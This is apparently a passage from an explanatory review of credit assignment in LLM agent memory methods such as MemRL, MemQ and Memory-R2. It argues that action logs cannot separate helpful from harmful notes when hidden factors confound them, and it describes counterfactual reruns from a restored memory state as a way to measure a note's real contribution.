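In all four methods, someone other than the agent decides where events begin and end. The methods that identify the responsible event most precisely also need people to mark it in advance. When an agent is at work, nobody marks Monday's note on dates as the one that will matter to a forecast the following week.

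### Which credit a log can settle

*From Reasoning to Agentic* proves that a record of what an agent read, what it did and the outcome may not be enough to tell even whether an action helped or did harm. This happens when something outside the record influenced both the action and the outcome.

Suppose half of a client's files have a fault that doesn't appear in the log. The agent happens to use a certain note on exactly those files, and every task succeeds. The faulty files might have failed without the note, while the note would have made no difference to the sound ones. In that case, using the note on a random file raises the chance of success from 50% to 100%. Alternatively, the faulty files might have been fine without the note, and the note would have ruined the sound ones. Using it on a random file then lowers the chance of success from 100% to 50%. Both cases produce identical logs,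 so no method that learns only from such logs, including MemRL and MemQ, can tell them apart.

The survey also proves that a comparison works when the experimenter restores the situation just before the action, tries both the action and an alternative, and lets everything afterwards follow the same rules. The average difference in outcome is then an unbiased estimate of the action's contribution. Memory-R2's reruns follow this recipe for one session at a time. An agent's store is easy to restore because it's only data, but a live website or a client who has already received an email is not. Of the 42 methods the survey examined in detail, 19 had an explicit mechanism for the difficulty of replaying a situation, and ten had one for information missing from the record.

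The same method could test the credit MemQ assigns to distant notes. An experimenter would restore the store to its Wednesday state and have the agent repeat the cleaning, the report and the forecast, with and without the note on dates. Each version would need many runs because a language model's output can vary. The difference in how often the forecast succeeded would be the note's actual contribution. If removing the notes that gained most from MemQ's links also did the most damage, the links would be tracking causes. Liao and colleagues report no reruns of this kind, and each one would take three tasks to check a single grandparent.
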